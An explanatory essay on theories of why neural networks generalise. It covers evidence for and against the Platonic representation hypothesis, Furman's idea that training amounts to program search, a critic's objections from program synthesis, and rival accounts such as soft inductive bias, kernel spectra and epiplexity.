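If good networks find the same few programs, their internal activity should become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this happens even when one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their main test used 1,024 photographs with captions. They found each photograph's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model, and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model. The two lists tended to overlap more for better language models.

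*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes later work that translated between the representations of different models using only their geometry, without paired examples. This would be hard if the geometries had little in common. The paper applies the same idea to recordings of brain activity.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent similarity between models arises by chance. Linear CKA, a common measure, scores how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar to each other. If two models assign unrelated random vectors of d numbers to the same n inputs, their score is about d/(n + d) instead of zero. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for vectors of 1,024 numbers and 0.8 for vectors of 4,096. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so they can look more alike even if they share nothing.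 They also tend to have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so extra layers make a high score by chance more likely.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as models improve, their representations become more similar in which items are close together, but not in the distances between items.

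Even this agreement is coarse. Among 1,024 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest one per cent, and some of them have little in common with the original. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger collections. Between one vision model and one language model, the overlap fell from 13.5 per cent with 1,024 photographs to 0.8 per cent with 15 million. For a photograph of a car in a larger collection, the vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still overlapped by 35 to 62 per cent in the large collections.

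When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest one per cent of neighbours instead of the nearest ten neighbours, the overlap between vision and language hardly changed with the size of the collection. So the models agree about broad categories. Longer captions improved the agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the text is not the only reason the agreement is weak. When ability is measured by reasoning tests, the agreement between recent language models and vision models has also levelled off, contrary to the original trend.

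In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons confused whether agreement is local or global with whether it extends to exact distances. For each model, they join the 1,024 items into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then count how many of the 1,023 links two models share. This overlap also grew with model size, so they conclude that agreement about which items are related is global as well as local. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match closely, the trend flattened. However, the tree isn't a purely global measure, because it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of all the links. The main test also uses the same small collection, so it doesn't answer Koepke and colleagues' objection.

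Similar representations need not mean similar programs either. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where its activity first predicts whether its answer will be correct. Linear CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, so the models seem to encode questions similarly but produce answers differently. In a baseline test, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the architecture.

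The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on those that most got right. If success came from finding the same program, one would expect the opposite. Mathematics was the exception, with similarity scores of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so successful models have to use similar ones. This fits Furman's hypothesis well, but they offered the explanation only after seeing the result. Their scores may also be too high, because chance alone can produce a high linear CKA when representations with more than a thousand dimensions are compared on only a few hundred problems.

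### What a program is in a space of weights

Furman names two gaps in his argument. One is that nobody has defined what it means for a network to contain a particular program. The definition has to depend on the weights, because a memorised table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 and the angle algorithm are different programs that compute the same function.

It is hard to divide the space of weights into regions with one program each, because programs are discrete and weights are continuous. Suppose a network's output is A(x) + s × B(x), where B is an extra subroutine and s is a weight. As s falls from 1 to 0, the output changes smoothly, and no value in between, such as 0.5 or 0.01, marks the point where the network stops using B.

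Furman thinks the answer may lie in the degeneracy that singular learning theory measures. When s is exactly 0, the weights inside B can take any values without affecting the output, so these settings form a distinct set with extra freedom. Furman hopes such sets can serve as the discrete programs. Gradient descent rarely brings a weight to exactly zero, though, so the theory would also have to cover networks that are close to one of these sets but not in it.

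### How small steps could find a program

The other gap is how gradient descent could find a short program when the loss doesn't depend on program length and known methods of program search take exponential time. Furman looks for the answer in how a network's weights determine the function it computes. He argues that other factors seem to matter less, because networks train reasonably well with many different optimisers and settings. The loss function can't be the explanation either, since polynomials trained with the same loss do much worse.

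If the outputs could move in a straight line from their starting values to the correct ones, the squared loss after a fraction t of the distance would be (1 − t)² times its starting value, so it would fall at every step. The loss itself is therefore not an obstacle. But training can follow this line only if small changes in the weights produce the right changes in the outputs, and for sparse parity with many hidden bits they usually don't.

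Furman suggests that programs with shared parts may be close together in the space of weights, and that simple programs may lie on the path to more complicated ones. Training could then add one piece at a time. The staircase functions of Abbe and colleagues can be learned this way. With 100 input bits, there are 970,200 ways to choose the three bits of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ in order, but a learner that finds them one at a time has to consider at most 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 candidates. The parity of three bits has no such intermediate steps.

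Furman calls this idea speculative. If it is right, training favours programs that it can reach through a series of useful simpler ones, and the programs it favours need not be the shortest. That would explain the failure on parity, but it would weaken the comparison with Solomonoff's learner, which ignores how hard a program is to reach.

### A critic from program synthesis

One reader, who did a doctorate in a program synthesis lab, objected that Furman had restated a familiar idea. Researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection have a saying that learning programs is generalised curve-fitting, and the reader saw little more than that in Furman's argument. Furman replied that searching for a program is obviously a kind of function fitting, but it is not obvious that a neural network, which looks like a generic function fitter, behaves like Solomonoff's learner. Polynomial regression,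 for example, doesn't. This reply is fair, but it commits Furman to the strong version of his hypothesis, in which training is biased towards short programs and doesn't merely find functions that some program can compute.

The critic also objected to Furman's use of "program synthesis" to describe what deep learning does. For about 60 years, the term has meant generating programs from specifications or examples, often with logical solvers and in restricted languages. The critic thought "program induction" would be closer. Furman preferred "synthesis" because gradient descent seems to construct a program instead of listing candidates, and because "induction" suggests predicting sequences, which doesn't suit reinforcement learning. The critic replied that listing candidates is the first technique in an introductory course on program synthesis. The term therefore doesn't exclude listing candidates,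 as Furman wanted it to, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on the term.

After rereading the argument with "Solomonoff induction" in place of the disputed term, the critic found it clearer but unsurprising. The critic expects networks to be about as modular as living things, with many reusable parts but also a lot of awkward coupling, and to find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest. This weaker view fits the skull networks better than Furman's does. It is less useful for explaining generalisation, because an Occam bound depends on the length of the learned program, not on whether it has reusable parts. Furman answered that many scientists still deny even the weaker view, and that the question affects forecasts. If deep learning approximates an ideal learner, he sees no reason in principle to expect a hard ceiling on its progress.

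### Rival explanations

Several other accounts explain some of the same facts without referring to programs. They cover different puzzles:

| Account | Small networks are enough | Good predictions on new data | Training reaches a low loss | Similar representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program search | Yes | Yes | Left open | Yes |
| Soft preference for simple solutions | No | Yes | No | No |
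| Structure in the data | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Kernel spectra | No | For some targets | For very wide networks | No |
| Information for limited observers | No | Partly | No | No |

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the puzzles about generalisation are not specific to neural networks. A model can be flexible enough to fit almost anything and still be biased towards simple solutions that fit the data, which he calls a soft inductive bias. For instance, one can fit a polynomial with 100 terms to 20 points and penalise the higher powers, so that the model uses them only when they are needed to fit the data. PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds already apply to such models.

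This account does not require the simple solutions to be programs. One could test it against Furman's by comparing networks with other flexible models that have a soft preference for simplicity, on targets built from reusable parts. If networks need far fewer examples than these models, a soft preference is not enough to explain their success. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Wilson accepts that networks are unusual in learning their own representations and in working well on so many kinds of task.

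*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) attributes a model's performance to how well its built-in biases fit the structure of the world. If the structure of the data matters this much, separate networks may develop similar representations simply because they learn from similar data. Usama and Chang cite evidence that overlap in data and tasks causes this similarity.

An experiment could test this against the program hypothesis by comparing pairs of networks that learn the same rule from different-looking inputs with pairs that learn different rules from the same inputs. Furman's hypothesis implies that the pairs sharing a rule should agree more, at least in the later layers, while the data explanation implies that the pairs sharing inputs should. Koepke and colleagues found much closer agreement within one kind of data than between images and text, which so far favours the data explanation.

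In the kernel regime, theorists can make this kind of explanation exact. Each pattern of training errors shrinks at a speed set by its eigenvalue. If one pattern halves at every step, 20 steps reduce it to about a millionth of its size, but a pattern whose eigenvalue is a thousand times smaller keeps 99 per cent. A target made mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues is therefore quick to fit and usually needs few examples. Random labels contain all patterns about equally, so a network takes longer to fit them and doesn't generalise.

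The kernel account doesn't require the network to learn a program, but it holds only while the network's features stay fixed. Networks can learn staircase functions from far fewer examples than fixed features would require. This is evidence against kernels as a complete explanation, and for any account in which training builds new features, whether or not those features form a program.

Solomonoff's learner has unlimited computing time, which no real learner has. Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Among the models that respect the limit, they choose the one that minimises

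length of the model + length of the data encoded with its help

The length of this model is the epiplexity of the data, and the length of the data encoded with it is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the observer. Suppose a 1,000-bit model leaves 900,000 bits unexplained, while a 50,000-bit model leaves 700,000. If these are the only options, the epiplexity is 50,000 bits, because the larger model gives the smaller total. A repeated pattern has low epiplexity because a very short model describes it completely. The output of a pseudorandom generator with a fresh secret key also has low epiplexity, because no feasible model can predict it.

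*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, summarises the problems that motivated the measure. In classical information theory, a deterministic computation can't create information, yet models learn useful skills from synthetic data and from playing against themselves. Classical information also doesn't depend on the order of the data, but predicting the product of two large primes from the primes is much easier than predicting the primes from their product. Finally, training that seems only to match a distribution can produce subprograms that a model reuses elsewhere.

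Epiplexity bears mainly on generalisation, particularly to new kinds of task. One could test it by training networks on the same data in different orders. The shortest program for the data would hardly change, so if networks learn much more reusable structure from some orders than from others, program length alone can't explain what they learn. But epiplexity may not help with convergence. If its compute limit applies only to running the model, the measure leaves out the computation needed to find the model, which is what makes sparse parity hard.

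Zhao treats deep learning theory as "a family of partially overlapping explanatory programs", meaning programmes of research, rather than looking for a single explanation. Each identifies a real mechanism under its own assumptions and leaves other things out. For example, a generalisation bound can be valid but too loose to be useful, and a scaling law can describe how the loss falls without identifying the cause. Together these programmes address every column of the table, but they don't give a common explanation. The best evidence for Furman's hypothesis over this view would be a single measure of program complexity that predicts the network size, number of examples and training time needed for a wide range of practical tasks. If each of these three quantities needs its own measure, Zhao's description is more accurate.
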